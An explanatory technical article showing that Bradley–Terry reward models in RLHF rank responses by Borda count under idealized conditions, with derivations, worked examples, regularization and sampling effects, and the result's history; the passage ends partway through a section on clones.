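# How Bradley–Terry reward models aggregate conflicting preferences like a Borda count

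## Reward models, pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers fit a reward model, a function that gives each answer a single score, to those judgments, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. Because people disagree but each answer gets only one score, fitting the reward model resolves their disagreements by some rule, even if nobody deliberately chose one. Under certain conditions, that rule is the Borda count, a voting method that the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1770.

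### From comparisons to a trained language model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' instructions. They then collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

The second step begins with a prompt and several candidate answers to it, called responses. An annotator is a person who says which of two responses is better. For OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, who ranked several responses to each prompt. Their reward-model dataset covered about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and developers often split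 rankings into pairs before fitting a reward model. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected pairwise comparisons directly from crowdworkers, who held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two possible responses at each turn.

Annotators can usually indicate how strongly they prefer a response. According to Lambert, Anthropic's interface offered an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, but the developers kept only the direction of the preference when they trained the reward model, so slight and strong preferences were treated the same.

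The reward model itself is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward r(y), for a response y. (The reward also depends on the prompt, which stays fixed throughout, so the notation leaves it out.) In the third step the developers look for a policy π, meaning a probability distribution over responses, that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

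average of r(y) over responses from π − (1/β) · KL(π, reference policy)

The reference policy is the language model as it was before preference training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, so the second term penalizes the trained model for moving away from the reference policy. The number β is the optimization strength, and a larger β makes training push harder toward high reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), uses this convention, but many other papers use β for the inverse quantity.

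RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, which don't require annotators' preferences. But according to the September 2026 edition of Lambert's book, most preference tuning of language models still relies on Bradley–Terry reward models.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model is older than computers. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, who wanted to estimate the "playing strengths" of competitors from their results, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalized it in 1952. Applied to responses, it is the assumption that every response has a score r and that an annotator prefers y to y′ with probability

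σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Because only the gap matters, adding 10 to every score doesn't change any of the probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero.

Ten responses form 45 pairs, and in principle each pair could have its own independent probability. The Bradley–Terry model describes all 45 with nine free numbers, and its scores put the responses in a single order. If y usually beats y′ and y′ usually beats y″, then under the model y must beat y″ at least as often as y beats y′ and at least as often as y′ beats y″. No choice of scores can reproduce a rock–paper–scissors cycle, as Fang and colleagues point out.

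Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the ones that would have made the observed answers most probable. In practice they minimize a loss. Each comparison in which an annotator chose y over y′ adds

−log σ(r(y) − r(y′))

to the total. Suppose the reward model currently puts y ahead by 1. An annotator who chooses y adds 0.31 to the loss, while one who chooses y′ adds 1.31. The second annotator pulls the scores toward each other with more force than the first pulls them apart, and the fit comes to rest where the pulls balance.

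Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two responses, and 70 of them choose y. With no other data, the loss is lowest when σ(r(y) − r(y′)) equals 0.7, which is a reward gap of about 0.85. Two different populations could have produced this result. In one, all 100 people mildly prefer y, and each has a 30% chance of choosing y′ each time they are asked. In the other, 70 people firmly prefer y and 30 firmly prefer y′, and they would all choose the same way every time. The fitted rewards are the same in both cases because the counts are the same.

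The Bradley–Terry model follows the first reading, in which disagreement is noise around one score that everybody shares. Halpern and colleagues describe annotators under this model as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) states the same assumption, that annotators are identical and every comparison has the same noise level.

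One extension relaxes part of this assumption by giving each annotator u a reliability γ and replacing the probability above with σ(γ · (r(y) − r(y′))). A large γ describes someone who distinguishes sharply between good and bad responses, and a γ near zero describes someone who chooses almost at random. This helps with careless annotators but does little for those with opposed preferences, because everyone still shares the same r and only the precision with which they perceive it varies.

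*TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data, reports close to 80% agreement among human annotators on 300 prompts, where they could pick either of two responses or call a tie. This figure doesn't distinguish mistakes from real differences of taste in the remaining fifth of cases. Comparing separate groups of annotators helps somewhat. *Whose Gold?* (2026) uses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair, and reports large disagreement between the two groups on individual items. Few datasets allow such a test. PRISM, another preference collection, assigned one participant to each conversation, so no two people judged the same item, and HelpSteer2 contains averaged scores without annotator identities. Anyone who fits a reward model to such data cannot tell afterwards which of the two populations in the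 example produced the 70–30 split.

### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) introduced the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's answer but does not reach the reward model, which receives only the prompt and the response. They distinguish four sources of hidden context.

Preferences can depend on information the reward model doesn't have, most obviously because annotators are different people. In one hypothetical example, a company runs a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions and asks its customers which responses they find helpful. Some responses explain the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most of the customers come from well-off families and would rather read about something else. Which response a student prefers therefore depends on income, which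 isn't included in the reward model's input.

Different rating instructions have the same effect. Bai and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior and chose the more harmful response, which the developers then counted as the worse one. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. When the two sets are pooled, the instruction an annotator was following becomes hidden context, although it can be partly inferred from the conversation. A request for help with a bank robbery, for example, probably came from the second set. This may partly explain why reward models trained on the mixture did well on both sets, and why larger models did better.

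Annotators may also have information that the reward model lacks. If their preferences depend on the day of the week or the month, and the dataset does not record dates, the same person can correctly give opposite answers to the same question on different dates.

The last source of disagreement is error. A person may have a settled view of what each response is worth and still misjudge it a little on each occasion, through haste or fatigue. This is the only source that matches the Bradley–Terry model's account of disagreement. If the misjudgments are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the model is exactly correct. Treating error as a kind of hidden context lets the same mathematics cover all four sources, so nobody has to decide in advance how much of the disagreement is error and how much is conviction.

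### Pooling and win probabilities

A single person in a single situation, with all the context fixed, prefers y to y′, prefers y′ to y, or is indifferent. We score these outcomes 1, 0 and ½ respectively. The win probability P(y, y′) is the average score over the whole population, or equivalently the share of the population that prefers y to y′, with ties counting one half. P(y, y′) and P(y′, y) always add up to 1.

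In the admissions example, suppose that 80% of the customers are well off and prefer a response about campus visits, while the remaining 20% prefer the one about the Pell Grant. The Pell Grant response then has a win probability of 0.2 against the campus visit response. This probability doesn't show who prefers the Pell Grant response or how much the information is worth to them. A dataset of pooled comparisons is a sample from these win probabilities. Each comparison records which response was preferred, and over many comparisons of the same pair, the share that favor y approaches P(y, y′). A reward model can therefore learn only the win probabilities from pooled, anonymous data, however many comparisons the developers collect.

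A reward model has to turn a table of pairwise win probabilities into a single ranking. Voting theorists have long studied this problem.

### The Borda count

In an election under the Borda count, every voter ranks all the candidates. With m candidates, a voter's first choice receives m − 1 points, the second m − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. The candidate with the most points wins. Let five annotators rank three responses, A, B and C:

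| Number of annotators | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | B | A | C |

B collects 8 points, A collects 5 and C collects 2.

The same result comes out of pairwise comparisons, without anyone mentioning points. The points that a response earns on one ballot are simply the number of responses ranked below it, which is the number of head-to-head comparisons it wins with that annotator. The textbook chapter Stanford's *Aggregation* uses this identity in its definition of the Borda score: adding up points over ballots and adding up wins over pairs are two ways of counting the same thing. For the five annotators above, the win probabilities are:

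| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5 |
| B | 0.6 | – | 1.0 | 0.8 | 8 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 | 2 |

Each average is the response's points divided by 10, the most any response could earn (five annotators times two rivals). With n annotators and m responses, the average win probability is the points divided by n(m − 1). Siththaranjan and colleagues also include a comparison of each response with itself, scored as a tie. This moves the averages toward one half, here to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, without changing their order.

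The rescaled form applies more widely than the original because it doesn't require every rival to carry equal weight. It also doesn't need complete ballots, which no annotator could supply for the enormous number of responses a language model might give. Let D be the comparison distribution, from which the responses to be compared come. The Borda score of y is its average win probability against a response from D. When D gives every response the same weight, this is the classical count.

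Two other standards are useful for comparison. A majority winner, also called a Condorcet winner, is a response that more than half the population prefers to each other response. B is one here, but some populations have none. Average utility is how much a response is worth to each person, averaged over the population, and neither ballots nor pairwise choices record it directly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in an idealized form of reward modeling, one response receives a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda score is higher, meaning that people prefer it more often, on average, to the responses it is compared with. In this setting, developers pool comparisons from people who disagree, for whatever reason, and fit a Bradley–Terry reward without any record of who gave which answer.

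## Why the fitted reward ranks responses by their average win rate

With two responses, a Bradley–Terry fit can reproduce the observed split exactly, as in the 70–30 example. With three or more, there are more win probabilities than free scores, so when people disagree the fit usually gets some of the probabilities wrong. But each response's errors cancel out across its comparisons with the others, so the fit still matches its average win rate. The Borda ranking follows from this.

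### The derivation

Suppose a developer has unlimited comparisons for one prompt. Each comparison draws two responses, y and y′, independently from the comparison distribution D and puts them to a random member of the population. Up to a constant factor, the average loss is

L(r) = − average of P(y, y′) · log σ(r(y) − r(y′)), over y and y′ from D.

Every pair comes up in both orders, so the formula counts the annotators who choose y′ as well as those who choose y.

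Now hold all the rewards fixed except r(y), and consider the comparisons between y and one rival z. Write s for σ(r(y) − r(z)), the predicted probability that y wins. When an annotator chooses y, raising r(y) lowers the loss at rate 1 − s. When an annotator chooses z, raising r(y) increases the loss at rate s. The first event has probability P(y, z) and the second has probability 1 − P(y, z), so the net rate is

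−P(y, z) · (1 − s) + (1 − P(y, z)) · s = s − P(y, z),

which is the predicted win probability minus the observed one. The full derivative averages this over all the rivals and multiplies it by D(y), the frequency with which y comes up. Halpern and colleagues write it as

∂L/∂r(y) = D(y) · average over z from D of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)].

At the minimum every one of these derivatives is zero. Since D(y) is positive, it divides out. Writing r* for the fitted reward, what remains is

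average over z of σ(r*(y) − r*(z)) = average over z of P(y, z).

The left-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for y, and the right-hand side is y's Borda score. The two are equal for every response, even if the model predicts individual pairs badly.

The last step turns this agreement into a ranking. Let f(t) be the predicted average win rate of a response with reward t:

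f(t) = average over z from D of σ(t − r*(z)).

Each term rises as t rises, so f is strictly increasing. By the condition above, the Borda score of y equals f(r*(y)), with the same function f for every response. If y has a higher Borda score than y′, then f(r*(y)) is greater than f(r*(y′)), so r*(y) must be greater than r*(y′). The converse also holds, so the fitted reward and the Borda score rank the responses identically.

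### What the derivation assumes

The proof uses four assumptions:

- The data are unlimited, so the share of annotators who chose y over z in the dataset equals the win probability P(y, z).
- Every response has its own free score. The derivative moves r(y) and leaves all the other rewards where they are, which a neural network generally cannot do.
- Both responses in a comparison come independently from the same distribution D. Every response then faces the same field of rivals, and this is why one function f serves for all of them.
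- The loss has a finite minimizer.

The ranking result does not assume that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The win probabilities can come from any population, including one whose majority preferences form a cycle, as long as P(y, z) and P(z, y) add up to 1. The logistic curve enters only through the loss the developer chose to minimize.

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that every pair of distinct responses is equally likely to be compared, while Halpern and colleagues allow any distribution D. Two independent draws from D are sometimes the same response, but comparing a response with itself doesn't affect the fit, because the model always predicts one half and a tie counts as one half.

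The same calculus applies to a finite dataset, where it equates each response's observed number of wins with its predicted number over the comparisons that actually took place. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, credit this version to a 1979 paper by Stephen Fienberg. If every pair appears equally often, the fitted scores therefore rank the responses by their wins in the sample, even if the sample is small, though sampling noise can make that ranking differ from the population's. If some pairs appear more often than others, so that some responses meet weaker rivals, the fit adjusts for the strength of those rivals, and its ranking and scores may not follow raw win rates.

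Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, call the equality of observed and predicted wins the retrodictive criterion. They report a defense of it by Thomas Jech. As Stob summarized it in 1984, the results alone give little basis for claiming that a team should have expected to win more games than it did. Hamilton and colleagues find this argument appealing but note that it overlooks the bias that a finite number of games can introduce.

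### A worked example

Let 100 annotators rank three responses, a, b and c:

| Number of annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | a | b | c |
| 30 | b | c | a |
| 10 | c | b | a |

In a group of 100 people, sixty prefer response a to response b, and the same sixty prefer a to response c. Ninety prefer b to c. If responses are sampled uniformly and each response's comparison with itself counts as a tie, the Borda scores are 0.57 for a, 0.60 for b and 0.33 for c.

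Setting the reward of b to zero, the fitted rewards are about −0.15 for a and −1.17 for c. The reward model therefore ranks b first, as the theorem requires. Its predictions for the three pairs are some way off:

| Pair | Observed | Predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 46% | −14 points |
| a over c | 60% | 74% | +14 points |
| b over c | 90% | 76% | −14 points |

The fitted model's win rate for a is 14 points too low against b and 14 points too high against c, so a's average win rate is 60% in both the data and the model. The errors for b and c also cancel, so their average win rates are 65% and 25% in both.

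Response b scores higher than a because of their results against c. Since b beats c nine times in ten and a beats c only six times in ten, fitting these results on a single scale favors a higher score for b. The direct comparison between a and b favors a higher score for a. No set of scores can fit both, and minimizing the loss gives b a small lead.

A different population could have produced the same rewards. Suppose that 60 annotators rank the responses b, a, c, another 30 rank them a, c, b, and the remaining 10 rank them c, b, a. Now 70% prefer b to a, whereas 60% preferred a to b before. But the average win rates against rivals are still 60% for a, 65% for b and 25% for c, so the fit is the same. When all pairs appear equally often, the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is a sum of two parts. The first is the sum of each response's reward times its number of wins, and the second depends only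 on the rewards and on how often each pair appeared. The data on which response beat which therefore affect the fit only through the win totals, which statisticians call a sufficient statistic.

Hamilton and colleagues describe another way to reach the same fit, due to Robert Henery (1986) and Harry Joe (1988). The method is to choose, from all tables of win probabilities with the observed average win rates, the one with the greatest entropy, which leaves the outcomes of individual comparisons most uncertain. For a uniform schedule, this is the table that the Bradley–Terry fit predicts, which in the example is the one with 46%, 74% and 76%. The fit preserves the average win rates, which both populations share, and discards everything that distinguishes the two.

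Anyone can compute the fit by hand with a method that Zermelo devised for chess tournaments. He worked with strengths, which are the exponentials of the rewards. Starting from equal strengths, his method repeatedly replaces each strength by

wins of y ÷ sum over rivals z of [comparisons between y and z ÷ (strength of y + strength of z)].

If all pairs are compared equally often, the first pass gives each response a strength proportional to its average win rate against its rivals, which is 0.60 for a, 0.65 for b and 0.25 for c. With b's reward fixed at zero, a's reward is then −0.08 and c's is −0.96. A second pass moves them to −0.11 and −1.14, and further passes settle at −0.15 and −1.17. The first pass already gives the Borda ranking, and later passes only widen the gaps between the rewards. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026)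 notes that the method always converges when a solution exists but can be slow, and that a variant by Mark Newman is typically much faster. Developers of reward models minimize the loss by gradient descent instead.

### When no finite fit exists

If one response wins every comparison, raising its reward always lowers the loss, so no finite reward minimizes it. Likewise, if every response in one group always beats every response in another, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two groups' rewards widens.

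Lester Ford showed in 1957 that this is the only obstacle. As Butler and Whelan summarize his result, finite scores exist if and only if the responses cannot be divided into two groups where one group won every comparison between them. In Fang and colleagues' version of the condition, each observed win is an arrow in a network, and it must be possible to get from any response to any other by following the arrows.

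The fitted rewards can therefore stay finite even when annotators are unanimous about one pair. In the earlier example, all five annotators preferred B to C, but C beat A 40% of the time and A beat B 40% of the time, which completes the circuit from B back to B. The fitted rewards are about 0.97 for B, 0 for A and −0.97 for C. The model therefore gives B an 87% chance of beating C, although all five annotators preferred B.

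A single annotator's ranking of four responses violates the condition. The higher-ranked response wins each of the six comparisons, so no two responses have a finite difference in fitted score. This is common in preference datasets, where many prompts have comparisons from only one person. Reward models still produce finite scores, partly because their scores for different prompts share the same parameters and partly because developers stop training after a limited number of steps.

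Butler and Whelan's paper handles these cases by sorting the competitors into groups whose members are connected by wins in both directions. Within each group, an ordinary fit gives finite scores. When one group always beats another, its members' fitted probability of winning is 1.

If every pair has a positive chance of being compared, this limiting fit still ranks responses by Borda score. Every member of the winning group always beats every member of the losing group, so it has a higher Borda score. Within a group, results against outsiders add the same amount to every member's score, so they don't affect the order. Without a finite minimizer, however, the rewards have no definite values, so the theorem doesn't hold as literally stated.

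### Adding a penalty

A common remedy is to add an L2 penalty to the loss, (λ/2) times the sum of the squared rewards, with λ > 0. If a reward goes to infinity, the penalty then eventually rises faster than the rest of the loss falls. Siththaranjan and colleagues include this term in their theorem, and Fang and colleagues point out that it guarantees a unique solution for any set of comparisons.

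The penalty also makes the fitted rewards sum to zero. Without it, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the loss unchanged. (Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the unpenalized loss as strictly convex, which overlooks these shifts, but their theorem doesn't depend on that claim.)

The penalty changes the condition at the minimum. The derivative gains a term λ · r(y), and after division by D(y) the condition becomes

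Borda score of y = f(r*(y)) + (λ / D(y)) · r*(y).

Under uniform sampling, D(y) is the same for every response, so the right-hand side is still a single increasing function of the reward. The ranking is therefore exactly the Borda ranking for any λ. The penalty only pulls the rewards closer together. In the worked example, the unpenalized rewards, shifted to sum to zero, are 0.44 for b, 0.29 for a and −0.73 for c. With λ = 0.1, they shrink to about 0.18, 0.12 and −0.31.

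This argument fails when responses are sampled unequally, because λ / D(y) is larger for responses that rarely appear. The penalty for a given reward is the same for every response, but a rare response has fewer comparisons to offset it. A good response that rarely appears can therefore rank below a worse one that appears often.

The worked example shows this if the 100 annotators stay the same but a and c each make up 45% of the draws and b only 10%. The Borda scores, now weighted by how often each rival appears, are 0.635 for b, 0.555 for a and 0.415 for c. Without a penalty, b has the highest reward. With λ = 0.2, the fitted rewards are about 0.07 for a, 0.06 for b and −0.13 for c, so a ranks above b despite having a lower Borda score. For this population and the loss L defined above, a overtakes b at a λ of about 0.11.

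A small enough penalty preserves the order if the unpenalized fit is finite and no two Borda scores are equal. Weighting each squared reward by D(y) makes the theorem hold for any λ. The penalty is then (λ/2) times the average squared reward of a sampled response, and D(y) cancels from the penalty term as well, so the same increasing function again relates reward to Borda score for every response. Penalizing rewards as they occur in the training comparisons applies this weighting automatically, because frequent responses are penalized more often.

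### Why the logistic link matters

The link is the function that turns a reward gap into a probability, though statisticians often use the name for the inverse function. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic curve σ as its link, and the exact match between observed and predicted average win rates depends on that choice.

The best-known alternative to Bradley–Terry is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, also called the probit model, which replaces σ with Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. It is the correct model if people's misjudgments of each response are independent and normally distributed. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the two models usually give very similar fits in practice.

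To see what changes, take any increasing link F with slope F′ and repeat the derivative. The comparison of y with z now contributes

[F(d) − P(y, z)] · F′(d) / (F(d) · (1 − F(d))), where d = r(y) − r(z).

The expression in square brackets is still the predicted probability minus the observed one, now multiplied by a weight. For the logistic curve, the slope equals σ(d) · (1 − σ(d)), so the weight is 1 for every pair and the unweighted errors have to cancel. For the normal curve, the weight is about 1.60 when the rewards are equal, 1.81 at a gap of 1 and 2.43 at a gap of 2. Errors therefore count for more on pairs with a larger gap in reward, and the weighted errors have to cancel instead.

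In the worked example, the probit fit differs only slightly from the observed win rates. It predicts that a wins 59.6% of its comparisons with the other two responses, against an observed 60%, and that b wins 65.5%, against an observed 65%. Both give the same order, but a modest change to the population can make the orders differ. If 60 annotators rank the responses a > b > c, 22 rank them b > a > c, and 18 rank them b > c > a, then a wins 71% of its comparisons on average and b wins 70%. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks a above b, as the Borda count does. A probit fit to the same data puts b slightly ahead, because everyone prefers b to c and the probit likelihood gives extra weight to the errors on the lopsided comparisons with c.

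The logistic link is also the only one that makes the weight constant. A constant weight requires F′ to be proportional to F · (1 − F), and the logistic curve is the solution of that equation, up to a change of scale. Hamilton and colleagues present this argument as one of their many routes to the model. They also present a related 1963 result by Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber, which shows that the model must be Bradley–Terry if the win totals contain all the information in the data about the competitors' strengths. As *Ludometrics* (2018) notes, the Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression with its canonical link, and canonical links are the ones for which the fitted totals equal the observed totals.

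The Borda result therefore depends on the choice of loss. If a developer switched to another loss for pairwise comparisons, the model would still aggregate conflicting preferences, but generally by a different rule, possibly one without a name.

### Order without distances

The theorem determines the order of the rewards but only weakly constrains the gaps between them. The function f that converts rewards into Borda scores depends on all the responses in the set, so the same average win rate can correspond to different reward gaps in different sets.

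A gap also doesn't reliably indicate how people split on a pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.15 in favor of b would mean that 54% of people prefer b to a. The true figure is 40% in one of the two populations that produce this gap and 70% in the other. If the model described the annotators accurately, each gap would equal the log-odds of that comparison. When people disagree because they want different things, the gaps are whatever values make the model's average win rates match the observed ones.

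A penalty further changes the gaps between rewards. Under uniform sampling and a very large λ, the rewards become proportional to the Borda score minus one half, so the curvature of the logistic function disappears. Two developers who fit the same data with different penalties would get the same ranking but different rewards. This matters when someone trains a language model on the rewards, because that training responds to the size of the gaps as well as the ranking.

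### The history of the result

Halpern and colleagues trace the agreement between observed and predicted wins to Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments (which Hamilton and colleagues date to 1928). Zermelo assumed that each chess player has a fixed strength and that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. He estimated the strengths by maximum likelihood and found that the estimates reproduce each player's number of wins. Bradley and Terry arrived at the same model independently in 1952, for experiments in which judges compare items two at a time. In 1957, Ford also assumed fixed strengths, added the condition for a finite solution, and proved that the iterative method reaches it.

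Henry Daniels published a paper in 1969 on round-robin tournaments, where every competitor meets every other. Hamilton and colleagues credit him with noticing a connection between the Bradley–Terry model and what we would now recognize as a version of PageRank, the algorithm for ranking web pages. In a 1983 paper on incomplete tournaments in popular sports, Jech assumed that odds multiply along a chain, so if i is a 2-to-1 favorite over j, and j is a 3-to-1 favorite over k, then i is a 6-to-1 favorite over k. This assumption is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model. Jech claimed that it gave the "one and only one correct way" to compare the teams' records, a claim Hamilton and colleagues consider a little bold.

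According to Halpern and colleagues, all these authors assumed that the win probabilities come from a Bradley–Terry model. On that assumption, every competitor has a true strength, and it is helpful that the method for estimating it matches predicted wins to observed wins. Ranking by average win rate then gives the same order as ranking by true strength, and there are no conflicting preferences to resolve.

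The link to voting came later. In *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009) compared the two methods. Halpern and colleagues credit them with the version of the theorem closest to their own, which assumes that the win probabilities are known and that each alternative's score can take any value. In machine learning, Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal explored similar results in a 2014 paper on ranking from pairwise comparisons. According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, that paper did not consider hidden context.

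Siththaranjan and colleagues gave the interpretation that matters for reward models. They assumed unlimited data, uniformly chosen pairs, a freely adjustable score for each response and an optional L2 penalty, but they allowed hidden context of any kind to affect the win probabilities. Their mathematics was nearly the same as that of Zermelo's successors, who had treated disagreement as chance. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead treated it as a set of votes and the fit as a way of counting them.

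Later work has sometimes stated the result more broadly. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) introduces it under the heading "RLHF Implements Borda" and leaves the formal statement to an appendix. The heading is a fair summary of the idealized theorem, but as a description of a deployed system it goes further than the proof, which covers a single prompt, a separate score for every response and comparisons drawn from one common distribution.

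## How the choice of comparisons changes the ranking

A response's Borda score is an average over the alternatives it is compared with, so it depends on which alternatives are used and how often each appears. Developers can reverse the fitted ranking of two responses by showing annotators a different mix of responses, even if nobody's preferences change.

### The one-quarter threshold

In the worked example, the win probabilities are 0.6 for a over b, 0.6 for a over c, and 0.9 for b over c. Suppose developers draw both responses in each comparison independently from a distribution D. Counting a response's comparison with itself as a tie, the Borda scores are

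a: 0.5 · D(a) + 0.6 · D(b) + 0.6 · D(c)

b: 0.4 · D(a) + 0.5 · D(b) + 0.9 · D(c)

The first minus the second is 0.1 · D(a) + 0.1 · D(b) − 0.3 · D(c). Since D(a) + D(b) = 1 − D(c), this simplifies to

0.1 − 0.4 · D(c),

which is positive exactly when D(c) is below one quarter. So a outranks b if c makes up less than a quarter of the compared responses, and b outranks a if c makes up more. How the rest divides between a and b doesn't matter. Uniform sampling gives c a third of the draws, which is why b came first in the original fit.

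For any two responses y and y′, the difference in Borda scores is the average of P(y, z) − P(y′, z) over rivals z drawn from D. Changing D can reverse their order only if y does better against some rivals and y′ does better against others. Here b does better than a against c, while a does better than b against both a and b. No choice of D can put c above a or b, because c never does better than either against any of the three.

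If the Bradley–Terry model described the population correctly, the distribution of comparisons D wouldn't affect the ranking. A response with a higher true score would do better against every rival, so it would have a higher Borda score under any D. The fitted ranking depends on D only when the win probabilities don't fit the model, which can easily happen when people disagree.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example in which a very small change in sampling is enough. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, but uses the same Bradley–Terry loss and so produces the same Borda ranking of implied rewards. Their population has two equally common types of people, and each type follows its own Bradley–Terry model:

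| Response | Reward for type A | Reward for type B |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 6 | 3 |
| y₂ | 1 | 9 |
| y₃ | 4 | 4 |

Type A strongly prefers y₁ to y₂, and type B strongly prefers y₂ to y₁, so y₂ is only very slightly ahead in their direct comparison. But y₁ wins about 57% of its comparisons with y₃, while y₂ wins 52%. If y₁ and y₂ appear equally often, raising the share of y₃ from 2% to 4% moves y₁ from second place to first, with the scores crossing at about 3.7%. Shirali and colleagues stress that the effect remains even with unlimited comparisons and complete coverage of the responses.

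### Irrelevant alternatives

In voting theory, independence of irrelevant alternatives is the requirement that the collective ranking of two alternatives depend only on how people rank those two. The Borda count violates it. In the worked example, a beats b by 60 to 40 when c is left out. When c is included under uniform sampling, b wins, although nobody's preference between a and b has changed.

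Changing how often c is sampled is a more gradual version of removing it. Removing c sets D(c) to zero, but D(c) can also take intermediate values, which have no equivalent in an election with a fixed list of candidates. D(c) has some value even if the developer never decides whether to include c.

The Borda count's violation of this requirement is not a strong objection by itself. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any rule for turning people's rankings into a collective ranking of three or more alternatives must violate it, unless the rule ignores unanimous preferences or always follows one particular person. Results against c can also be useful evidence about a and b if annotators share one underlying score and disagree only through error, just as two chess players' results against a common opponent help predict a match between them. But the calculation is the same when annotators disagree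 because their values conflict, and then the 90% who prefer b to c have told us nothing about whether b is better than a.

### When pairs are not drawn independently

So far, both responses in each comparison came independently from the same distribution, so every response faced the same rivals. Suppose instead that the developers compare only a with b and b with c, equally often, and never a with c. Two pairs and two free score differences leave no conflict to resolve, so the Bradley–Terry fit reproduces both win probabilities exactly:

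r(a) − r(b) = log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

r(b) − r(c) = log(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.20

Response a ranks first by reward, but b now has the higher raw win rate. Response a's win rate is 0.60, all from comparisons with b, while b's is 0.65, the average of 0.4 against a and 0.9 against c.

With the reward of b fixed at zero, the possible selections of pairs give these results:

| Pairs compared | Reward of a | Reward of b | Reward of c | Ranking |
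|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | −0.15 | 0 | −1.17 | b, a, c |
| a–b and b–c | 0.41 | 0 | −2.20 | a, b, c |
| a–c and b–c | −1.79 | 0 | −2.20 | b, a, c |
| a–b and a–c | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | a, then b and c tied |

Each two-pair fit matches its data perfectly but is far off on the missing pair. The first predicts that a beats c 93% of the time, but the true figure is 60%. The second predicts that b beats a 86% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. The third predicts that b and c are equally likely to win, although 90% of annotators prefer b. A developer who tested any of these fits on held-out comparisons of the same two pairs would not detect the error.

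The general condition replaces the distribution D with counts. Let n(y, z) be the number of comparisons between y and z. At the minimum of the unpenalized loss, every response y satisfies

sum over z of n(y, z) · σ(r*(y) − r*(z)) = sum over z of n(y, z) · P(y, z).

As before, predicted wins (left) equal observed wins (right), and this holds for any selection of pairs, provided a finite fit exists. But when responses face different rivals, no single function f converts every reward into a win rate. A response with a win rate of 0.60 against strong rivals can therefore have a higher reward than one with a win rate of 0.65 against weaker rivals.

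Part of the Borda interpretation holds under weaker conditions than independent sampling. If responses y and z are compared equally often with each other response x, so that n(y, x) = n(z, x), the one with more wins gets the higher reward, however often other pairs are compared. The full Borda ranking holds if n(y, z) is proportional to D(y) · D(z) for every pair of distinct responses, as it is when responses are drawn independently from D.

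Suppose the developers start with equal numbers of a–b and b–c comparisons and gradually add a–c comparisons. Response a stays ahead of b until there are half as many a–c comparisons as there are of each other pair. At that point a and b tie, and with more a–c comparisons b is ahead.

If every pair appears at least once, developers who know how often each pair was compared can correct for those counts. They can weight each comparison of y with z by D(y) · D(z) / n(y, z), where n(y, z) is the pair's count and D is the distribution over responses they want. They still have to choose D, and no weighting can recover the preference between two responses that nobody compared.

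### Clones

A clone is a response identical or nearly identical to another in the set. Suppose the developers add an exact copy of response a to the worked example and sample the four responses uniformly. The share of c falls from a third to a quarter, so a and b tie with Borda scores of 0.55. A second copy of response a reduces c's share to a fifth and puts a first, with a score of 0.54 to b's 0.52.

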